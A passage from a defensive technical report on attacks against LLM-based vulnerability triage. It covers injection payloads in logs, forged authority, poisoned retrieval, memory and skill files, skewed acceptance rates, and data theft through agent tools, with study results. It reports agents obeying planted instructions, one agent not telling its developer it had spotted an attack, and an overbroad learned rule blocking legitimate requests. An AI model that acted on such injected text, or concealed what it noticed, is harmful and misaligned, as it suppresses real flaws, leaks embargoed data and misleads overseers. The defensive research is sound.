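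They tried four kinds of payload. The first was a direct override, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions and classify the record as benign. The second forged authority with a note, supposedly from an administrator, that the entry was whitelisted and should be marked benign. The third imitated the log's structure with a fake end-of-log tag followed by a final verdict of "benign". The fourth was an override prefixed with the label "base64" to make it look like encoded data.

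The model had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response (remediation). Each task ran under four defences:

- Naive prompting gave the model the fields as plain text and a one-line role description.
- Structured prompting put each field inside labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data.
- Sanitising added a filter that replaced likely injection phrases.
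- Constrained output used structured prompting without that filter, and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels.

Four payloads, four defences and three tasks make 48 combinations. In classification, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious record benign. In remediation, it succeeded if the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it accepted the injected text, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgment that the record contradicted. These are the success rates for the two payloads that worked:

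| Task | Payload | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Remediation | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Remediation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

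Direct overrides suppressed none of the malicious records in classification under any defence, and they succeeded in at most 15% of cases in the other two tasks. The fake base64 payload never succeeded. It serves as a rough control, since the model evidently recognised the attacks when the added text was not persuasive. We can learn little from it about real encodings, because the text after the label was ordinary English.

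Across all tasks and payloads, average success fell from 26.6% with naive prompting to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages somewhat understate the risk, because half of the payloads hardly worked even with naive prompting, and an attacker who knows which payloads work would use those. For forged authority and imitated structure alone, the success rates in the table average about 50% with naive prompting and 24% with constrained output.

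The defences also cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. Forged authority succeeded in classification more than twice as often with constrained output as with structured prompting, a gap larger than the margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the model's choice of answers makes its deference to the forged role more likely to push it towards "benign", but they did not test this explanation. They also did not test constrained output together with the phrase filter, a combination that a real team would probably want to try.

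### Why summaries are the most exposed

A classifier produces a single label, and an obvious attack in a record strongly favors one answer. Writing a summary requires many smaller choices about what to include and how much doubt to express. An attacker can succeed by influencing any of these choices, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

With naive prompting, imitated structure made 96% of the summaries fail, but the researchers counted no explicit benign labels among them, so most monitoring that looks for a wrong label would find nothing. Their count must have been strict, though, because the one failed summary they print describes an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic "classified as benign".

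The broader definition of failure for summaries could account for some of the difference between tasks, but probably not most of it. The researchers also counted milder classification errors, where the model downgraded a record without calling it benign, and these stayed below 8%.

Constrained output helps because the model cannot write a reassuring paragraph, but it still chooses among templates after reading the payload. In 38% of cases, imitated structure led it to choose the wrong one. This matters a good deal for the hypothetical team, whose duty officer may see only a one-page summary.

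These percentages come from tests of one small, older model on synthetic logs. Real logs contain truncated fields and formatting errors, which could help or hinder an attacker, and a 12-page report gives a sender far more room to persuade than a username does. The attackers in the experiment also had only one attempt. The results do show that old intuitions about injection can mislead. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that direct overrides would succeed in 92% of naive classifications, but none succeeded against the real model.

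### Whether suppression is easier than inflation

Newer models resist crude persuasion better, at least when they review code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones. With a neutral prompt, gpt-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files. When told that the code had no flaw of the relevant kind, it flagged 3.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 97.4% to 75.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 only from 95.7% to 88.8%. Gpt-4o-mini was the most suggestible of the six, which is a reason to expect a stronger model to show lower rates than those in the log experiment.

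But these detection rates are hard to interpret. With the neutral prompt, gpt-4o-mini also flagged almost all the repaired files, and even Opus 4.5 correctly passed only 12% of them. When the researchers checked the explanations, they found that 46% to 71% of the correct detections, depending on the model, rested on an unrelated issue. The framing mostly changed how readily the models flagged files, since there was little careful reasoning for it to disrupt. The misleading sentence was also part of the prompt, which an outsider does not normally write.

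In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, with notes that looked like the output of a code analyser. Some false notes described a missing safety check as present, and others described an existing check as missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of adding text.

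False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven new models with a hypothesis fixed in advance, and false assurances again affected verdicts more than false alarms did, though the size of the difference varied by model.

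*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that a prompt emphasising the benefits of a "safe" verdict, such as keeping the development pipeline moving, suppressed vulnerability detection. A warning about the breach that might follow a missed flaw had little effect. The suggested reason is that models already associate vulnerability detection with preventing breaches, so the warning adds nothing new.

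Inflated severity claims may work better in vulnerability triage than they did in these studies, where the models had the code and could check an alarm against it. The hypothetical team's model has only a PDF about a closed-source commercial product, so it can't verify a claim that a check is missing. Bounty hunters also need only occasional success, since they lose little when a report is rejected.

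Content that lowers a severity score is still more worrying than content that raises one, partly because of how triage works even without language models. An engineer who tries to reproduce a false critical report will discover that it is false, but a true report with a false low score goes to the bottom of the queue, and possibly nobody examines it again until an attack succeeds.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tried to reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities into open-source projects through pull requests (proposed code changes) that two commercial review tools would assess. Simple persuasive templates did not work and sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion. The researchers then rehearsed on a private copy of the review system, had a model rewrite the description after each rejection, and got 32 of the 33 changes approved.

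One successful description contained a formal-looking proof, with sets and an inequality, that bypassing the access controls was "mathematically impossible". The proof assumed the property that the removed code had enforced. The reviewing model rated the security of the change 10 out of 10 and praised the analysis. So a model can reject a blunt assertion and still accept a detailed argument for the same false conclusion.

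### One accepted claim in the CVSS formula

The effect of a single false prerequisite on a CVSS 3.1 score is easy to calculate. In this example, an attacker can exploit the VPN flaw over the network, with low complexity and no user action. Scope is unchanged, so the direct damage stays within the gateway's area of control. The impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. Only the privileges the attacker needs beforehand are undetermined.

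CVSS assigns a number to each answer. Network access is 0.85, low complexity 0.77, no user interaction 0.85, and each high impact 0.56. Required privileges count as 0.85 if the answer is none, 0.62 if low and 0.27 if high. For unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these formulas, with the metric names shortened here:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

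Base score = round up (the smaller of Impact + Exploitability and 10)

C, I and A are the three impacts, AV is the attack vector, AC the complexity, PR the required privileges and UI the user interaction. If the impact is zero, the score is zero. The score is always rounded up to the next tenth, so 7.108 becomes 7.2.

The impact part is the same whatever the report claims about logging in:

6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44] = 5.873

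The privileges change only the exploitability:

| Privileges required | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.235 | 7.108 | 7.2 |
| Low | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| None | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |

If anyone on the internet can exploit the flaw but the model believes the sentence saying that only administrators can, the score drops from 9.8 (critical) to 7.2 (the lower end of high). If the sentence is true and a bounty hunter leaves it out, the score rises from 7.2 to 9.8. The vector string changes only between PR:N (no privileges required) and PR:H (high privileges required).

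Having ordinary software calculate the score avoids models' arithmetic mistakes, but it offers no protection here because the software would correctly calculate 7.2 from a false input.

### The same claim at a branch of the SSVC tree

SSVC has no field for privileges, but the sentence about administrators can still affect the decision. CISA's guide to the decision tree (2022) asks whether an attacker can reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them. One effective barrier makes the answer "no", and a login requirement usually counts as one. If an attacker can run code on the machine without logging in, the answer is probably "yes".

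Take the branch of the tree where the technical impact is total and the consequences for essential functions and public well-being are high, as they might be for a gateway used by hospitals. The outcomes are:

| Evidence of exploitation | Automatable | Not automatable |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no public proof of concept | Attend | Track* |
| Public proof of concept | Attend | Attend |
| Active exploitation | Act | Act |

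The team's proof of concept is private, so the top row applies. The false login requirement changes the outcome from Attend to Track*. Attend calls for supervisors' attention and a fix sooner than the standard update schedule, while Track* leaves the fix to that schedule. On this branch, the claim affects the outcome only while the flaw is unknown to the public, which is when the team depends most on the report.

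Under the US directive, which sets its own deadlines, the same change in automation extends the deadline for an internet-facing gateway from three days to 14. A second false claim could delay the fix further. Suppose the report also says that the vulnerable page belongs to an internal management interface, and the model therefore answers that the gateway is not publicly exposed. If both claims are accepted, the CERT/CC table gives "fix on system upgrade", meaning the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The answer on exposure would be wrong, because the question concerns the whole machine and not one page, but the mistake is easy to make. The delay wouldn't look irregular either, because CISA (2026) announced the directive as a way to fix high-risk flaws quickly while deferring action on lower-risk ones.

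Agreement between a moderate CVSS score and a low-urgency SSVC outcome gives a team very little reason for confidence if both depend on one sentence from one sender.

The guide also has no "unknown" option. Where evidence is missing, CISA chooses the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events. An experienced analyst may remember such events, but the assumption most readily available to a model is often the one the sender supplied. The team could record "unproven" next to each assumed answer, even though the tree allows only yes or no.

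### Scoring before seeing the submitter's claim

The sender's opinion of the severity is fairly easy to remove. Before the model scores the VPN report, the pipeline can take out the proposed CVSS vector, words such as "critical", the rubric, the sender's credentials and any finished assessment. The model then scores the technical description, and the pipeline compares the result with the sender's proposal and sends the case to an analyst if the difference is large. Elastic's system applies a related rule, in which a separate review step scores each report before reading the score from the first analysis.

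When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions from the rehearsed pull requests and left only the code changes, the review tools detected the vulnerability in every affected case. This defense is harder to apply to vulnerability reports. They are mostly description, so removing every sentence that could influence the verdict would leave the model with nothing to assess.

Independent scoring protects against anchoring, the pull of a number or label that someone has already proposed, but it does much less to protect against unverified claims about what an attack requires. If two models each read "only administrators can reach this page," both will record that the attack requires high privileges, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The text has to present the access restriction as the sender's claim until someone checks it.

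### Asking for evidence field by field

NIST's published comparisons with suppliers' scores are an example of a field-by-field check. In one entry in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025), the supplier had entered low privileges and high complexity for a flaw. NIST changed privileges to none and complexity to low, and gave a reason for each change. It changed the privileges field because its analyst had identified no privileges an attacker would need. Such disagreements can arise in good faith, and the format makes the disputed answer easy to see.

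The invented team could require the model to name the evidence for every answer and treat the sender's bare assertion as insufficient:

| Answer | Insufficient support | Evidence the team could check |
|---|---|---|
| High privileges required | A statement that the page is for administrators | The exploit fails on a test gateway when nobody has logged in |
| Reachable over the network | A screenshot of an outside connection | The exploit works from a separate test network |
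| Total technical impact | The word "takeover" in the title | A harmless test command runs with full control of the gateway |
| Active exploitation | "We have seen this in the wild" | Reliable reports that the team obtained from another source |

For log alerts, Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind a benign judgment and recommend inaction only when software can check the supporting evidence. A model can detect many forged claims of authority if it knows where each field came from. An exception that an administrator really approved will be in the ticket system, so the model should give no weight to one that appears only in a username typed at a login prompt.

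Telling the model to be sceptical is unreliable. Liu and Gao found that an instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to raise accuracy by 18 points, but the gain disappeared on new data. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and the next call received the notes together with any refutations. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance.

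That check requires comparing the claims with evidence that didn't come from the sender. Liu and Gao's models had the source code. The team would need a copy of the gateway software, a test machine or an answer from the vendor. If the team has only the PDF, a second call to the model can find contradictions between pages 4 and 9, but it will not detect a lie that is consistent throughout the document.

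### When the evidence is false

Requiring evidence also gives capable senders a reason to fabricate it, and screenshots and log extracts are easy to alter. The bogus proof in the pull request shows that a model may treat a false claim as more credible when it comes with elaborate support. A pipeline that gives more weight to detailed reports could therefore favour the senders who put the most work into their fabrications.

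Reproducing the exploit is much better, but it answers only some questions. Suppose the group that wants to suppress the VPN flaw sends a proof of concept that logs in as an administrator and then takes over the gateway. The team runs it, and it works as described. This shows that an administrator can exploit the flaw, but not that only an administrator can. The login step may be unnecessary and included only to make the flaw look less severe.

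The team can next run the exploit without the login. If it still works, the claim was false and the score rises to 9.8. If it fails, the team has learned only that this version fails, because the sender may have written it to depend on the login and someone else may find another route to the same bug. CISA also notes that a login requirement stops being an effective barrier if another unpatched flaw gives attackers an account.

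Claims that raise a severity score are easier to prove by experiment than claims that lower it. One successful exploit without a login proves that attackers don't need one, provided the test machine resembles the gateways in use. A claim that attackers need special access implies that no easier route exists, which a few experiments can support but not prove.

One response is to enter "none" for privileges until somebody demonstrates a barrier. This makes suppression harder but helps bounty hunters, who can leave the prerequisites out. The conflict is less serious if the team does not use the same score for both urgency and payment. It can handle the VPN report as a possible 9.8 while it investigates, warn the vendor on that basis, and hold any bounty until someone reproduces the flaw. This creates more urgent work on reports that turn out to be minor. A team that receives hundreds of reports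 a month may not be able to do this for every product, but it probably should for a gateway that faces the internet and protects hospitals.

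## Corrupting the rules, examples and records the model consults

The team's model judges reports by applying a decision framework of scoring rules, policies, examples and past cases. A false entry in that framework can distort every later judgment that draws on it, including judgments of reports from honest senders, while a false claim in the VPN report can distort the judgment of that one report.

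The model receives the framework from several sources. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, accompanies every request. A skill file contains instructions for one type of task, such as scoring flaws in network equipment, and the model opens it when a case seems to need it. Retrieval adds policy documents and past cases that resemble the new report. Some systems also have a memory, where the model keeps notes from one session to the next. Others supply acceptance rates, the share of earlier reports in each category that turned out to be valid. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples, changes the model itself.

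| Part of the framework | Who can usually write to it | What a false entry affects |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The engineers who run the pipeline | Every case |
| Skill or rule file | The engineers, and the outside author of any file they install | Every case in which the model opens the file |
| Policy documents | Anyone who can edit the shared folder | Every case for which the search returns the document |
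| Past cases | Analysts, and indirectly anyone who submits a report | Every similar report |
| Memory | The model, after reading outsiders' text | Every session that retrieves the note |
| Acceptance rates | Software that counts outcomes, and so indirectly anyone who submits a report | Every report in the category |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever selects the training cases | Every case until the next training run |

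Outsiders have no permission to edit the rules, examples or records, but past cases, memory and acceptance rates all absorb outsiders' material in normal operation. Wang and colleagues call retrieved content and training data only "partially trusted", though they say most researchers treat both as trusted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that private memory limits the scale of an attack, while a shared store can affect many agents at once. A whole team normally shares one case archive.

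### A planted document that retrieval ranks highly

A typical retriever converts the query and every stored document into lists of numbers, scores each document by how similar its list is to the query's, and passes the few with the highest scores to the model. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking does not account for whether a document is trustworthy.

Suppose the invented team's pipeline retrieves five documents for each report, and an attacker wants it to underrate flaws in the VPN gateway. The attacker gets a document into the collection, perhaps by publishing a technical article on a site the team indexes or by submitting a report that the team archives. The document has two parts, which *TRIS* (2026) calls the trigger and the payload. The trigger repeats the words of the likely query, such as the gateway's name and "login bypass", so that the document ranks highly.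 The payload is the false statement that the gateway's management page is never reachable from the internet. When the next report about the gateway arrives, the pipeline retrieves the planted document as one of the five.

A poisoned document may also push the document that would have corrected it out of the retrieval results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this displacement as a separate failure because it happens before the model follows any instruction. A model trained to ignore embedded commands would still lack the evidence it needed.

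Attackers don't need to plant many documents. *TRIS* describes PoisonedRAG, a 2025 attack that had a success rate above 90% with five planted documents per query. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks that use only one document per target.

Security tools are a natural target because much of their reference material is public. *VulTriage* (2026), for example, describes a vulnerability detector that retrieves entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-maintained list of flaw types. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), the attacker plants false knowledge in a public repository and waits for security agents to retrieve it. The planted knowledge misled agents in the same way across 11 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities on seven platforms. The experiments used a single agent design, but the researchers expect the result to hold for other agents that rely on retrieval and have little local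 evidence. The invented team is in this position because it has no source code for the gateway.

One defence tests how much the answer depends on each document. The system in *RAGuard* (2026) generates an answer from all the retrieved documents, then generates it again with each document left out in turn. It flags a document if removing it changes the answer substantially or makes the model less uncertain. With 10% of a question-answering collection poisoned, a retriever trained to resist planted text still let 7.2% of attacks succeed, and the leave-one-out check stopped them all.

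These tests involved only factual questions, and triage would probably be harder. Removing a genuine rule that settles a case also changes the answer, so the check could flag the most useful document in the set. The check might also miss several planted documents that make the same false claim, because removing any one of them would change little.

### An instruction stored in one session and obeyed in another

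Memory lets a malicious document affect an assistant's answers in later sessions. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the PDF gets the assistant to save a note that the team treats this vendor's management pages as low priority. Three weeks later, a colleague who never sees the PDF asks about another flaw in the same product, and the assistant retrieves the note and applies it as a team preference.

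Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each step of such an attack. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories, 700 pairs in all. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does. An automated search produced a reusable text that persuades a model to save whatever memory the attacker inserts. These are the results for the 200 memories about actions, when the model managed its own memory and the later request was on a related topic:

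| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differ mainly in whether they store the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a memory of this kind, but usually acted on it once it was stored. Across all three steps combined, an estimated 3% to 66% of attacks on actions succeeded for related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% succeeded for unrelated ones. The low rate for unrelated requests gives a triage team little protection, because the team deals with the same vendors and types of flaw every week.

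These rates reflect a well-optimised attack. When the researchers simply hid the false memory in an invented user review, GPT-5.5 stored it in only 2.5% of cases. An optimised warning in the system prompt cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6%.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) started at a later point, with the malicious instruction already in files that a coding agent consults. They tested two models in Claude Code and two in OpenAI's Codex, with ten trials per setting. One planted note contained an instruction to install an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities. Three models installed it in 80 to 100% of single-session trials. The fourth, GPT-5.2, never ran the installation, but it accepted the instruction as legitimate and in one case moved it into AGENTS.md,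 the file Codex loads at the start of every session.

A planted instruction also stays in the file when a model refuses to follow it. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed a planted rule to print the user's private key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every multi-session trial. A later session on a cheaper model would read the same file. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because in the second session it found the key-printing code already in the project and treated it as precedent. A triage model that consults past cases could similarly repeat a bad decision by using it as an example for the next case.

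The studies disagree about how easily outside text gets into these files. Gadgil and colleagues' exploratory attempts did not readily succeed. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports average injection rates of 73.7% for the agent OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code. The attacker's effort probably explains much of the gap, since the higher figures came from a purpose-built attack. The same study found that a defensive prompt substantially reduced writes to memory but gave limited protection once the instruction was stored.

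### A tampered skill or rule file

Training a model to obey the operator and ignore commands in data does not help with a tampered skill file, because the whole file is instructions the model is supposed to follow. The team might download a skill for scoring network equipment that contains forty sensible-looking instructions, one of which is to send a copy of each case to an outside backup service.

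*SKILL-INJECT*, a benchmark released by Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues in February 2026, measures how often coding agents follow such lines. It has 23 skills and 202 pairings of a planted instruction with an ordinary task. Some instructions are plainly destructive, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Others, like the backup line, are acceptable in some organisations and harmful in others.

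Without a policy on whether the ambiguous instructions were allowed, agents carried them out in 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. The plainly harmful instructions succeeded in a single run in 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of cases. A system prompt policy forbidding the ambiguous action reduced the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. Under the same policy, the rate rose to roughly 43% if the attacker could also change one sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent loads into the system prompt.

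Attacks worked better when the skill file pointed to a script containing the harmful code, since agents often ran the script without reading it. Ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time this way, compared with 53.8% when the instruction was in the skill file itself. Screening skills with another model before installation helped somewhat. The screening models approved 88 to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the tampered ones, but most of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instruction a policy had expressly authorised. A triage team has many unusual but legitimate rules, so it would have to review many of these rejections by hand.

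A more recent experiment found no clear effect from subtler tampering. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave three newer agent set-ups a project rule file that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. Across 36 programming tasks, the share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In the 30 pairs of runs where only one version was secure, that version was written with the file in 15 pairs and without it in 15.

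This is some evidence that a bad rule does not automatically produce bad work. But with one run per task, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and models have strong defaults for coding tasks that they can fall back on. They have no comparable default for how one national team ranks VPN flaws, so they may depend more on the written rule.

The agents' comments did not reliably show whether the file had done harm. In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned this in its final message to the developer in only four of them. Three of the 18 sessions produced insecure code where the run without the file had been secure, and two produced secure code where the run without the file had been insecure.

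### A slow stream of submissions that shifts the base rate

An attacker can also corrupt the material the model consults without adding any false records. Suppose the team has received 40 reports of login bypasses in remote-access products and accepted 12 of them, and the pipeline gives the model this 30% acceptance rate as background. A group that is exploiting such a flaw then submits plausible but invalid reports of the same class from different accounts. The analysts correctly reject every one, which lowers the rate.

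Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. The odds that a new report is valid equal the odds from past cases multiplied by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose the next genuine report contains evidence four times as likely to appear in a valid report as in an invalid one, and the team investigates any report with at least a 50% chance of being valid.

| Invalid reports planted | Accepted / total | Odds from past cases | Odds after the new evidence | Chance that the report is valid |
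|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 / 40 (30%) | 12 to 28 | 1.71 | 63% |
| 21 | 12 / 61 (20%) | 12 to 49 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 60 | 12 / 100 (12%) | 12 to 88 | 0.55 | 35% |

Twenty-one planted reports, fewer than one a week over six months, push the genuine report below the threshold. If the team then closes it as invalid, the record becomes 12 out of 62, and the next genuine report starts with slightly worse odds. The error is treating the attacker's reports as evidence about what other people send, so an audit of the planted cases would find no mistakes in them. A bounty hunter could exploit the same error in the other direction by submitting many trivial but valid flaws in a category before an exaggerated one.

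A language model does not apply Bayes' rule this neatly, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of shifted acceptance rates. The closest evidence is in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026), which studies SED, a defence that reviews an agent's past sessions, identifies harmful ones and writes general rules to prevent a repeat. In the paper's attack, a hidden instruction got an agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote was often too broad and discouraged adding members at all.

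Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership requests in ten runs of five tasks. After one poisoned session, it completed 18. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the defence still blocked all 60 repeats of the original attack, so testing only its security would have revealed no problem. The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction, and three of the five models that Noor and Jiang screened did not.

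Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED failed. For example, none of ten forged records of harmful actions misled its judge, because it checked what the agent had actually done. Learning from a real event did more damage to SED than the forged records did. Even with no attacker involved, SED sometimes classified legitimate actions as harmful and could then write restrictive rules based on those mistakes.

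Noor and Jiang tried two repairs in a separate batch of runs, where the poisoned agent completed 52% of legitimate requests without either repair. Showing SED a similar but legitimate case when it wrote the rule raised this to 82%, and testing each new rule against automatically generated legitimate requests raised it to 88%. On a second model, the legitimate example worked better than the automatic test (72% against 60%), but neither restored full performance. If the invented team let its model write lessons from rejected reports, it would need at least this kind of check to avoid a lesson such as "login bypasses in this product are usually invented".

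### Controlling who can change the framework

The team can sign its rule files digitally and have ordinary software refuse any file without a valid signature. Elastic protects its rules by building them into fixed images. If the pipeline also records which version of the rules was behind each decision, the team can find every case that a bad version affected. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the approved rule may still be wrong. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing such files as carefully as code. It makes sense to require a second person to approve any change to a rule that governs hundreds of decisions. This also makes it harder for one insider, or an attacker with one stolen account, to rewrite the rules.

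Submitted and approved text should be in separate stores. Two alternatives, screening text before storing it and ranking trusted sources higher, both did badly in *Utility Under Attack* (2026). Screening rejected none of 360 false memories. Adding a bonus for trusted sources to the similarity score was statistically no better than no defence. This method fails because a closely matching false entry still ranks above trusted ones if the bonus is small, while a large bonus prevents an untrusted entry from ever appearing alongside a moderately similar trusted one, however relevant the untrusted entry is. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise reports that filters applied when a memory is written are much less effective against attacks that go beyond direct corruption.

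With separate stores, the scoring step looks up rules and examples only in the approved store. The pipeline can still search submitted reports for duplicates, but it labels what it finds as senders' claims. That label has to stay with the text when a model summarises it or saves it to memory. Otherwise, a malicious rule from an untrusted source can return later as trusted guidance, as Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Devil is in the Context*.

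Neither the store of approved examples nor the acceptance rates should be updated automatically. An analyst can choose which closed cases to add to the store and can count a burst of similar invalid reports as one event. The team could also defeat the attack in the worked example by keeping acceptance rates out of the scoring step and using them only to plan staffing.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad note can do harm. They also help with accidental errors. In *MemSecBench* (2026), for example, a memory system stores a temporary instruction without its time limit, which makes it a permanent rule. But expiry may not remove a poisoned note's content. In the model of memory in *MemoryDojo* (2026), the record of each session is used to write the next notes, so an agent that retrieves a poisoned note may save its content again under a new date. The expiry period should therefore be counted from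 the date of the original source, and deleting a note should also delete whatever the model derived from it.

All these controls make the system slower to correct its errors. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that writing to memory and retrieving from it aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also makes attacks easier. Suppose a firmware update exposes the VPN gateway's management page to the internet, while an approved rule still describes the page as internal. A system that learned from each correction could change the day an analyst noticed, but one that needs a signed change and a second approver might take until the end of the week and would underrate every relevant report until then. Frozen acceptance rates have the same weakness. A rate fixed in 2025, when curl received many bad reports, would have led a model to underrate the much better reports that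 arrived in 2026.

The team can reduce this delay by making it easier to suspend a rule than to write one. Any analyst could suspend a doubtful rule immediately, and the affected cases would go to a person. A replacement rule would still need two approvals. An insider could abuse suspensions to overload the analysts, but not to make the model quietly close a report.

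## When the triage system can act: leaked secrets and changed code

A language model that can only write text does no damage until someone acts on that text. Many triage systems also give the model tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox, posting a comment or running a command. The surrounding software runs a tool when the model writes a request in an agreed format, so any text that influences the model's output can also influence what the software does. The software acts with a credential, usually a password or token stored by the operator, and the mail server or code repository treats the request as coming from the organisation.

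A sentence in the VPN report could lead the hypothetical team's model to look up other open cases about the same vendor and mention them in its acknowledgement to the researcher. This would reveal several embargoed flaws to a stranger. Neither step would look unusual in a log, because searching cases and answering researchers are both part of the model's job.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

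*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in that content telling the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

A triage agent always reads untrusted content, because its job is to process documents from strangers. It usually has some private data too, such as past cases still under embargo. The route for that data to leak is easier to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or shows the user a link to click. Even a tool that only reads web pages can be enough. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a website that got Claude to look for a user's profile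 by following links letter by letter. The pages Claude opened spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to whoever ran the site. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found on pages it had fetched. For the invented team, the most ordinary route is the reply to the researcher.

Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases in Willison's 2025 list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Those fixes do not protect an organisation that assembles its own agent from separate tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes this easy to do. A single connector can also provide all the capabilities such an attack needs. GitHub's official MCP connector could read public issues, access private repositories and submit changes. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner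 used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information about its user.

The combination describes how data is stolen, but an agent that can't send data outside can still do other damage, such as lowering a severity score, closing a ticket or altering code. The later Agents Rule of Two covers this by treating the ability to change a system like the ability to communicate externally.

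### Five demonstrations

Most of the documented cases involve GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. In a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or propose a change through a pull request. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, in response to such events. A workflow often holds secrets, such as an API key for a model and a token that lets it act on the repository. Issue-triage bots that run in such workflows are probably the closest public equivalent to the invented team's pipeline.

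Security researchers demonstrated the following five attacks:

| Case | Who could write | What the agent could read | Credential or access | Way out | What the vendor fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Anyone who could email an employee | The employee's mail and files | The employee's own access rights | An image address that loaded automatically | Microsoft changed the service |
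| RoguePilot, GitHub Copilot in Codespaces (February 2026) | Anyone who could open an issue and a pull request | Project files and a file of secrets | A token to read and change the repository | An automatic download by the code editor | GitHub patched the flaw |
| Comment and Control, three GitHub agents (April 2026) | Outside contributors | The project and the secrets of running programs | API keys and GitHub tokens | Comments, logs and a pull request | Anthropic blocked one command, Google added prompts, GitHub was exploring restrictions |
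| GitLost, GitHub Agentic Workflows (July 2026) | Anyone who could open an issue in a public repository | Private repositories | The workflow's access to those repositories | A public comment | Nothing in code, according to the finders |
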